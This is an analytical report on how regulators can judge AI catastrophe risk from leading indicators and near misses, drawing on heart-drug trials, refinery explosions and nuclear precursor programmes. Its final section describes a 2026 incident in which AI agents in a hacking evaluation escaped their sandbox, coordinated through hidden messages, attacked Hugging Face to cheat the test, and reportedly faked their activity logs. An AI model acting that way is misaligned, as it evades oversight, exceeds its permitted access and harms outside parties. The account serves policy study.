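Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress the beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. American regulators approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder.

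The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this expectation. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how every patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while researchers used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats went away. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent. The researchers then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo. This design favoured the drugs, because it left out patients whose extra beats had not responded.

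After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. These were the final counts for the two drugs:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
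| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 per cent of the patients on a drug died, against 3.5 per cent of those on a placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. A second trial continued with moricizine, and *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that researchers stopped it early too, because more patients were dying on the drug.

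The extra beats did predict sudden death, so the surrogate met Prentice's first condition. It failed the second because the drugs also affected survival in some other way, which the researchers could not identify at the time. Without the trial, doctors might have gone on prescribing the drugs for years, because they could see a patient's extra beats disappear, and a later death was not unusual for someone who had survived a heart attack.

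The trial could reveal the mistake within two years because deaths were common and a placebo group showed how many to expect. AI catastrophes are rare, and regulators who want to prevent them have no equivalent of a placebo group.

### How a rule can improve the indicator and not the risk

The same thing can happen when the treatment is a rule. Suppose AI companies that investigate security alerts quickly also have fewer serious break-ins. A legislature notices this and requires every company to close each alert within 48 hours. The average time to close an alert falls sharply, and the law's sponsors call it a success.

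But the quick companies may have been safer because they had competent managers and enough staff, and the rule provides neither. Engineers at the other companies might meet the deadline by closing alerts without reading them, which would barely change the risk. They might also stop looking for intruders who haven't set off an alert, because that work doesn't count towards the target, and the risk would then rise while the indicator improved.

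The original comparison between companies correctly showed how the indicator was related to break-ins when nobody was trying to change it. But a rule gives people a reason to change the indicator in whatever way is easiest. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

### Good injury records before two explosions

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The victims included contract workers who had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012). BP's chief executive had praised the refinery for its "best year ever" in 2004, although audits and investigations that year had found major unfixed safety problems.

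The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP appointed under James Baker, found that the company had judged its process safety mainly by injury rates. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. As injury rates improved, BP wrongly concluded that process safety was acceptable too. It also had some figures relevant to explosions, but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated.

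Five years later, on 20 April 2010, BP and Transocean executives visited the Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that kept anyone off work for a day. The rig exploded that evening and 11 people died. BP was a finalist for a safety award from the federal offshore regulator, which had already given BP and Transocean 15 such awards. The award criteria focused on personal injuries. Transocean, which owned the rig, based the safety part of its executives' bonuses on injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that Transocean paid safety bonuses for 2010, which the company called its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to the families of the dead.

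Hopkins (2009) explains in *Thinking about process safety* that most injuries come from falls, vehicles, crushing and similar accidents, which may have little to do with what the plant processes. A company can prevent many of these injuries with handrails and protective clothing, but neither stops gas from reaching a flame. Injury rates therefore fail even the first of Prentice's conditions, because they don't predict explosions.

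The Chemical Safety Board lists several other plants that had both good injury records and major accidents. The Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion killed seven workers there in 2010. The list is limited evidence, because many plants with good injury records never have a major accident. A proper test would compare how often plants with good and bad records have major accidents. Hopkins's argument about causes is better evidence, since it explains why the two kinds of accident need not rise and fall together.

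### Measuring the danger itself

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the oil industry and its main union to develop indicators that were about explosions and leaks. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published a standard in 2010 with four tiers:

1. Tier 1 events are the most serious releases of dangerous material, such as those that kill someone or cause a large fire.
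2. Tier 2 events are smaller releases.
3. Tier 3 events are challenges to a safety system, as when pressure rises so high that a relief valve opens.
4. Tier 4 indicators measure how well the safeguards are working, for example whether inspections and training happen on time.

The lower tiers provide more data, earlier, but are further from the outcome. According to the American Petroleum Institute (API), about 96 American refineries reported a combined average of 90 Tier 1 events and 216 Tier 2 events a year from 2020 to 2024. That is less than one Tier 1 event per refinery per year, and API warns that year-to-year changes in even the national total are usually too small to be statistically significant.

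Still, 90 events a year is far more than regulators have for AI catastrophes. If half of the refineries followed a rule that halved their Tier 1 events, there would be about 45 events a year under the old rule and 22 or 23 under the new one. Detecting a difference that large takes 68 events in total, so it would take about a year. If the new rule cut these events by only a tenth, detecting the difference would take about 33 years.

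It is less clear how well any of these indicators predict a disaster like Texas City. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (2019) and found a lot of writing about process-safety indicators but little empirical research. They concluded that most published indicators were not "solid" enough, and that nobody had yet demonstrated the expected logical connection between leading and lagging indicators.

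Researchers have tested safety climate surveys as a leading indicator. These surveys ask workers, for example, whether managers tolerate out-of-date drawings or the improper bypassing of safety devices. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared 2,188 workers' answers with the number of gas and oil leaks on 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, and the survey explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. But those installations had also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey, so workers may partly have been describing problems they had already seen.

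Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, surveyed 748 people at an oil and gas company in the Middle East in 2018 and 2019, and compared departments' scores with 12 years of records. Scores on a general safety survey had no significant relationship with recorded accidents and near misses. Scores on a process safety survey did, but in an unexpected direction. Departments with more process events in 2010, 2011 and 2013 had better scores in 2018, perhaps because they had improved in response. A regulator who took the good scores as proof of a good record would have been wrong.

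Leaks are common enough to study, but a major accident on a particular platform is harder to foresee. *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examined whether managers could have foreseen three serious close calls in Norwegian waters from earlier surveys. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year before, and the trends were so slight that managers might well have done nothing.

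### What jurisdictions could compare in frontier AI

Frontier AI has no established equivalent of the four tiers, but several indicators already exist or would be fairly easy to collect.

Published safety frameworks are the most obvious leading indicator, because California's law requires large developers to publish one and follow it. A regulator can count the companies that have a framework and the times they break it. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first prominent dispute over such a count. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to rate every new model from one to three in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6, a preview of that model, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing these ratings. The Midas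 Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under another of its frameworks and gave Astra the highest possible rating for dangerous cyber abilities. But the Midas Project says this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI has committed at least three breaches. A company that released the same models after the same tests, but had never promised to publish ratings, would have committed none. Because companies write their own rules, the easiest way for them to improve compliance is to promise less. The number of breaches is also a poor measure of how dangerous the models are. A regulator can probably learn more about the risk from Astra's cyber rating than from three missing tables, although a missing assessment of loss of control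 could be serious.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, regards companies' frameworks as early drafts. He suggests judging them by how often companies revise them and whether the companies list open questions and eventually resolve them. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His proposal is sensible while people are still learning how to manage AI risk, but someone also has to read the revisions, because a company could revise its framework every few months and make it weaker each time.

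Outside testing before release is another possible indicator. A regulator could record who tested each model, for how long, and with how much access. But a company that wanted a good score could hire a friendly tester, allow only a few days, and provide an earlier version of the model. A test can reduce the risk only if somebody acts on the result, so it would be more useful to know how often outside testing has delayed or changed a release.

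The security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has a clearer connection to catastrophe. Someone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it for an attack. RAND has proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs to the best-equipped governments. Companies could inflate their ratings by assessing themselves or by keeping a weak contractor's systems out of the assessment. An independent team that tried to break in would provide better evidence, though it might be less skilled or patient than a foreign intelligence service.

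The time from detecting an incident to reporting it is simple to measure, and the state laws already set deadlines for it. But a company can score well on this measure by detecting few incidents. Suppose one company finds 40 incidents in a year and reports five of them late, while another finds only one and reports it on time. The second company has the better record, but it may have found fewer incidents because it searched less. A company can also delay the start of the reporting period by taking weeks to decide whether an event counts as an incident. Regulators could correct for this by measuring how long incidents went unnoticed, or by staging mock incidents to see how many the company finds. Fast reporting plausibly limits harm that spreads slowly enough for others to stop it, but it would do little to limit a sudden disaster.

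Scorecards combine many measures into one grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The best overall grade in both of its 2025 editions was a C+. The experts rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more without changing how it works. An average can also hide a fatal weakness, since good governance doesn't make up for model weights that are easy to steal. Nobody knows whether, or by how much, a catastrophe is less likely at a company with a C+ than at one with a D.

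All of these indicators describe companies that operate in many states at once, so differences between states' scores would reveal little about their rules.

### Checking an indicator when the outcome is missing

Researchers would have to compare an indicator with actual catastrophes to learn whether it predicts them, but regulators need the indicator only because they have no catastrophes to count. Karnofsky notes that there are no case studies or statistics to work from for risks such as AI-assisted weapons. There are three partial ways around this problem.

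One way to justify using a leading indicator is a causal model, an account of how the disaster would happen and where the indicator fits in. For example, thieves have to get past a company's security to steal an AI model, so stronger security should make theft less likely, even if no stolen model has yet caused a disaster. But doctors also had a plausible causal model when they gave patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and some of those drugs turned out to increase deaths. A causal model usually covers the path to disaster that people have thought of, and may leave out other paths and the rule's other effects.

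Researchers can also validate an indicator on lesser harms, as the Norwegian study did with leaks. They could check, for example, whether AI companies with better security ratings suffer fewer ordinary thefts of data. This works best if the lesser harm is an early stage of the disaster, so gas leaks are a better check than sprained ankles on an indicator meant to predict explosions. Even closely related harms can mislead. In the heart trial, fainting, angina and repeat heart attacks were about as common among patients on the drugs as among those on placebos, so researchers who looked only at these would have thought the drugs were safe.

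The third option is to use evidence from other industries. If overdue maintenance predicts accidents in refineries, overdue security updates might predict them at AI companies. But Swuste and colleagues found little evidence for such indicators even in refineries and chemical plants, and results don't always transfer between much more similar cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for applying the trial's findings about heart attack survivors to patients with other heart conditions, without direct evidence that the drug would also harm those patients.

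Weight security does better than the other AI indicators on all three counts. The causal path from a break-in to a stolen model is well understood, lesser thefts are common enough to study, and banks and armed forces have long experience of protecting secrets. A regulator could reasonably prefer a rule that makes weights harder to steal, after checking that companies haven't neglected something else to comply with it. But better security wouldn't prevent a disaster caused by a paying customer, or by a model that its developer could no longer control.

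## When do near misses reveal the risk of disaster, and when do they mislead?

A near miss is closer to a disaster than an overdue repair is, because some of the steps leading to disaster have already happened. If investigators know which steps were still missing, they can estimate how likely those steps were. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which is probably the most thorough attempt to measure the risk of a disaster from near misses.

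### From a near miss to a number

The disaster here is core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. Fuel gives off heat even after the reactor has shut down, so it always needs cooling. Analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Each branch has a probability, and some paths end in core damage.

When an event occurs, the analysts fit it to the tree. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that for each failure that happened, they use the probability that the crew could not have recovered from it, and for the failures that might have followed, ordinary probabilities.

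Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails for good. Core damage would now require the other generator to fail (say a 5 per cent chance), then a steam-driven pump (4 per cent), and then the crew's efforts to restore power in time (50 per cent):

0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.001

This event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. If equipment was broken but wasn't needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. An event at or above 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor, which the agency reports to Congress.

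To estimate the risk for a whole group of reactors, analysts can add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years. Suppose that 100 reactor-years produce one precursor of 1 in 1,000 and two of 1 in 10,000:

(0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) / 100 = 0.000012

The estimated risk of core damage is 1.2 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If the analysts knew only that no core had been damaged in 100 reactor-years, the rule of three would give them an upper limit of 3 per cent per reactor-year, which is 2,500 times as high. The extra information comes from the branches, which replace one rare event with several more common ones that people can count. For example, plants test their diesel generators regularly, so engineers know fairly well how often one fails to start.

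### What the programme found

In 1971, staff at the agency that then regulated reactors put the chance of a major core damage accident at about 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that analysts in the precursor programme's first study reviewed about 19,400 plant reports and found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. They estimated the risk of severe core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 230,000 times the earlier figure. The study came out in 1982, so its analysts already knew about Three Mile Island. But many of the precursors predated that accident, and anyone who had collected them at the time would have had good reason to doubt the official estimate.

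Two of these events stand out. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the cables, which disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 4 in 10. In 1978 a power failure at Rancho Seco in California left the operators with false readings, so they were slow to send water to a steam generator and it boiled dry. The NRC puts the chance of core damage there at 3 in 10. These two probabilities add up to more than twice the total for the other 31 significant precursors that the agency lists for 1973 to 1979.

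Recent years have been much better. The last significant precursor on the list dates from 2002. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors of all severities between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. It also identifies a specific problem that operators can act on. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three of those years, which equals the programme's record.

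The NRC takes the lack of any rising trend as a sign that its oversight works. This is plausible but hard to test. By the formula used earlier for comparing two rules, 74 precursors are just about enough to detect a twofold difference in their frequency between the two halves of the decade. But two of the 74 account for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so any trend in that risk would depend mostly on when those two occurred. Jurisdictions that used precursors to compare their rules would face the same difficulty, because they might have many near misses but too few serious ones to tell which rule was safer.

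### Errors in the estimate

The most obvious source of error is a path to disaster missing from the event tree. Most of the NRC's plant models still don't include fires and floods that start inside the plant. Analysts began to consider earthquakes for all faulty equipment only in 2018, and high winds in 2020. They assess the missing hazards case by case, but one of the two worst precursors of the 1970s was a fire. Some events also don't fit any tree. For 1990, Sattison counts 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to analyse or knew too little about.

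Adding up the chances can also count the same danger twice. Suppose core damage requires two safeguards to fail in the same emergency, and each fails independently 1 time in 100. In 1,000 emergencies, the expected number of core damage cases is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1. But the first safeguard will fail about ten times, and each failure is a precursor with a 1 in 100 chance of core damage, which adds up to 0.1. The second safeguard will also fail about ten times and add another 0.1, bringing the total to 0.2, twice the true figure.

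The NRC warns its analysts against the related mistake of double counting when they enter a real maintenance outage, because its models already include the chance that a component is out of service for maintenance.

Shared causes have the opposite effect. In the storm example, the second generator had a 5 per cent chance of failing. But if contaminated fuel had stopped the first generator, it would probably have stopped the second too. Raising the second generator's chance of failure from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent would raise the chance of core damage from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50.

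Comparisons over time are risky too. The programme's estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about a fourteenth of the estimate for the 1970s. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems and added protection. But the programme later changed its models and its criteria for selecting events so often that Sattison advises against using its reports to determine overall trends.

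### The valve that stuck at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the flow of water to a steam generator. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and closed repeatedly to let off pressure, then stuck open. Water was escaping, but the operators' gauge showed the level rising, so they thought the system had too much water and stopped the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a second valve. The reactor had been running at low power, and the core was undamaged.

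Babcock & Wilcox had designed this reactor and a similar one at Three Mile Island. Joe Kelly, an engineer at the company, suggested in a memo that it tell its customers about the event. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a colleague named Walters replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out all right. Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency core cooling, sent a stronger warning in February 1978. Walters's reply and Dunn's memos later became exhibits at a hearing of the Kemeny Commission (1979), the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident.

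The company never sent its customers the clearer instructions that Dunn wanted. On 28 March 1979, the relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it was shut. They saw the water level rise and cut back the emergency pumps, as the crew at Davis-Besse had done. This time the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before the accident.

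The NRC was also receiving reports from plants, but had no systematic way to look for patterns in them. Even a precursor programme might not have picked out the valve. The NRC now puts the chance of core damage at Davis-Besse that day at 1 in 1,000, which only just qualifies as significant. When two pumps at the same plant failed a test that December, the figure was 3 in 100. The stuck valve was important because it exposed a mistake that well-meaning operators would probably repeat at any similar plant, which the calculation for a single plant doesn't measure.

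### One flood, two responses

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm sent waves over the dikes of the Le Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France. *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*, by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices, reports that water filled the basements of two fuel buildings and that two of the four reactors shut down. The flood also disabled some of the pumps needed to cool a reactor in an emergency.

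French officials treated the flood as a failure of their assumptions. Vial and Rebour explain in *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* that it cast doubt on the level of flooding that plants were designed for, and on their warning systems and emergency procedures. According to the French nuclear regulator, ASNR, a complete review of flood risk at the country's nuclear plants ended in 2007. It covered storms, high rivers, heavy rain, rising groundwater, burst tanks and combinations of these.

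Each site then had its own list of work, such as raising embankments and sealing the gaps between buildings. Inspectors from ASN, as the regulator was then called, checked the work and how sites behaved during real flood alerts. Two sites could not show the inspectors a completed record of the steps taken in their latest alert.

Japanese operators knew about Le Blayais. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company ran simulations suggesting that it had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company didn't follow them up and didn't tell the regulator about them until 7 March 2011. The regulator, in turn, had failed to review the company's simulations. On 11 March a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. In *10 years after Fukushima, outdated nuclear power plants are still the norm*, Kurokawa, who chaired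 the Japanese parliament's inquiry, and Meshkati call the disaster a man-made accident triggered by natural hazards.

This is a rare case of regulators responding differently to the same warning, but the outcomes alone don't show that the French response was better. No French plant has faced a wave like the one at Fukushima, and other countries that did little after Le Blayais have not been tested either. Stronger evidence comes from European regulators' "stress tests" of 124 reactors after Fukushima. The Carnegie Endowment reports that these tests confirmed the value of the changes made after Le Blayais but also found more to fix, which could cost $10 billion in France alone. France had learned a good deal from its near miss, but regulators found other gaps only after a disaster elsewhere.

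The lesson of Le Blayais could apply elsewhere because the causal path was simple. Water enters a plant and disables the backup equipment, and then the fuel overheats. Engineers in Japan could see how this might happen at their own plants, even though their reactors and seas were different. But nobody made them act on it. Sabel and colleagues found the same weakness in Norway's oil industry.

### Does every disaster come with 300 minor accidents?

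Regulators' task would be much easier if minor events and disasters occurred in a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed such a ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), estimating that for every serious injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle, and many have concluded that reducing the accidents at the base will proportionally reduce deaths at the top.

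The ratio changes with the technology. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, reduced serious crashes by a larger share than injury crashes as a whole. The ratio also differs between kinds of accident, as the good injury record at Texas City showed.

Nuclear precursors don't form a stable triangle either. Analysts assessed the events of 1984 and 1985 in parallel, and Sattison gives these counts for the three middle levels of severity:

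| Chance of core damage | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 14 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 16 |

In 1984 the triangle was upside down, with twice as many events at the most serious of these levels as at either of the others. In 1985 it was the right way up. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, though two years picked from a longer series are weak evidence. Estimating the number of serious events in 1984 from the number of small ones, using the 1985 ratio, would have given 4, when there were actually 16.

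A ratio can still hold within a single causal path. If one in 300 people who trip on a broken stair breaks a leg, mending the stair prevents both the trips and the broken legs. An event tree uses the same idea, with a separate ratio for each kind of near miss.

### Why near misses can be reassuring

Walters's reply to Kelly was typical. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people learn from obvious failures but tend to judge near misses as successes. In one experiment, participants read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. The mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck, depending on the version they read. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants judged the lucky manager much like the successful one and more favourably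 than the one whose mission failed.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Two groups saw the same data about failures, but one of them also read a paragraph about near misses. That group thought the drive was less risky and was more willing to attempt it.

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a flood wall is equally likely to be sound, with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a storm, or weak, with a 50 per cent chance. If it survives one storm, the odds that it is sound rise from even to about 2 to 1. But the people with the rover already had data on how often it would fail, so earlier lucky escapes gave them little reason to lower their estimate of the risk. A near miss can also reveal a danger. If the water stopped just below the top of the flood wall, the owner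 has more reason to think the wall is strong, but also more reason to worry that it is too low.

Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate the danger and take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Reassurance seems to be the more common response. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, says that these professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

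*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found a similar pattern among American airlines from 1990 to 2007, after controlling for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This is discouraging, because aviation has some of the best incident reporting of any industry.

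### Four conditions, and how AI meets them

Near misses are most informative under four conditions, all of which are easier to meet for reactors than for frontier AI:

1. Investigators know the path from the near miss to the disaster, including the safeguards that were left.
2. The system changes slowly enough for the lesson to stay true.
3. Operators report nearly all of their near misses.
4. The people who read the reports see a partial failure instead of a success.

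Regulators can do most about the last two. Sattison describes compliance with nuclear reporting rules as "virtually absolute", because inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe. AI companies have no resident inspectors, but a law could provide them. It could also require companies to list in each report the safeguards that remained and describe what would have happened if those had failed. This would make it harder for a company to conclude that everything had come out all right.

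Stability is much harder to achieve. *Nuclear Power, Risk, and Retroactivity* (Hammond, 2015) calls nuclear power "in some sense an ideal laboratory" for studying regulation, partly because its technology has changed relatively little. Suppose an AI company learns from its near misses that its monitoring software fails to detect 5 per cent of a model's dangerous actions, then replaces the model within months. The new model's figure might be 1 per cent or 40 per cent, and the old near misses would not reveal which. Lessons about passwords, staffing and ignored alerts should last longer, because those don't change with every model. A developer can also put a new model through the same situation thousands of times, which no reactor operator could do with a stuck valve, but the model may behave differently in a test than in real use.

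Mapping the causal path is at least as difficult. Analysts could draw a reasonable event tree for the theft of a model, since they know roughly what a thief has to do, but they have no comparable tree for a model that escapes human control, because nobody has seen the later steps.

Event trees also treat failures of the remaining safeguards as accidents, but a thief looks for the weakest safeguard, and a capable model might too. Suppose an intruder faces three safeguards, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 1 in 1,000. But an intruder who beats the first safeguard is probably more skilled than average. If that intruder has an even chance against each of the other two, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40.

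A regulator who added up such figures for AI would get a precise number with little evidence to support it. The same near misses could still show which mistakes other companies are likely to repeat, as the valve failure at Davis-Besse did for anyone who read Dunn's memos.

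## What did the AI near misses of 2026 teach regulators?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Nobody had told them to. California's reporting law had been in force for less than seven months, so the incident was an early test of whether regulators would learn of a near miss through such laws.

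### Ten weeks from the first message to disclosure

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Many copies of the models worked as agents, each choosing its own actions over many steps. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

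| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents in an internal service they all use |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices this and the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents; the staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The internal service has failed, and staff find that someone has taken control of it; they begin repairs |
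| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
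| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The incident injured nobody, but the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the site's public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

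The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack.

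Some of OpenAI's staff had seen unauthorised messages and internet use more than seven weeks before the company stopped the evaluation. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July repairs did not understand the significance of the messages. Similarly, after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse, a few engineers saw the danger, but the people who could have warned other plants did not act. OpenAI's first public statement mentioned none of these warnings, which appear in the technical report of 26 August.

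It is hard to say how close this came to a catastrophe. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The agents left a closed environment, worked together without permission and attacked an outside company, and their developer took about a week to notice. But the agents' goal was narrow, and some refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. To estimate the remaining risk as the NRC does for reactors, an analyst would need to know how likely a similar group of agents is to attack something like a hospital's computers, and there are no records from which to estimate that likelihood.

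### Did the law cover it?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text of the law in AGORA gives four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
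3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories require kinds of actual harm that the July incident did not cause, so the dispute is about the fourth. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reads the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports that reading. In context, "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, whereas ExploitGym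 was designed to make models hack the targets it gave them. KQED also describes an earlier test that fits the exclusion better, in which Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to do so.

One of the two remaining conditions is deception. In July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. According to Mission Local, a later investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

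The other condition is a material increase in catastrophic risk, which concerns what the behaviour demonstrates about future risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the incident was so far from the mass injury or billion-dollar damage in the law's definition. But the definition also lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the July incident involved both.

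California officials decided that the company did not have to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies the unmet condition. METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days after the hearing.

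The case for a duty to report is stronger now than it was at the hearing, but a developer could still honestly conclude that it had no duty to report, which is a serious fault in a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has grown, until they have the information a report is supposed to provide. In the nuclear industry, plants report first and analysts sort the reports afterwards. Fewer than one in 100 of the plant reports in the NRC's first precursor study described a precursor. Sorting them takes specialists, and a state emergency office without any could easily miss the important report among the trivial ones.

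Even if the law had applied, California might not have learned much, because a report needs little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena listed what regulators would want to know, including whether the company had seen similar behaviour before and how long it took to detect the breach. OpenAI answered both questions in its voluntary report. The public would also have learned less from a report to the state, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests.

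### One gap in three laws

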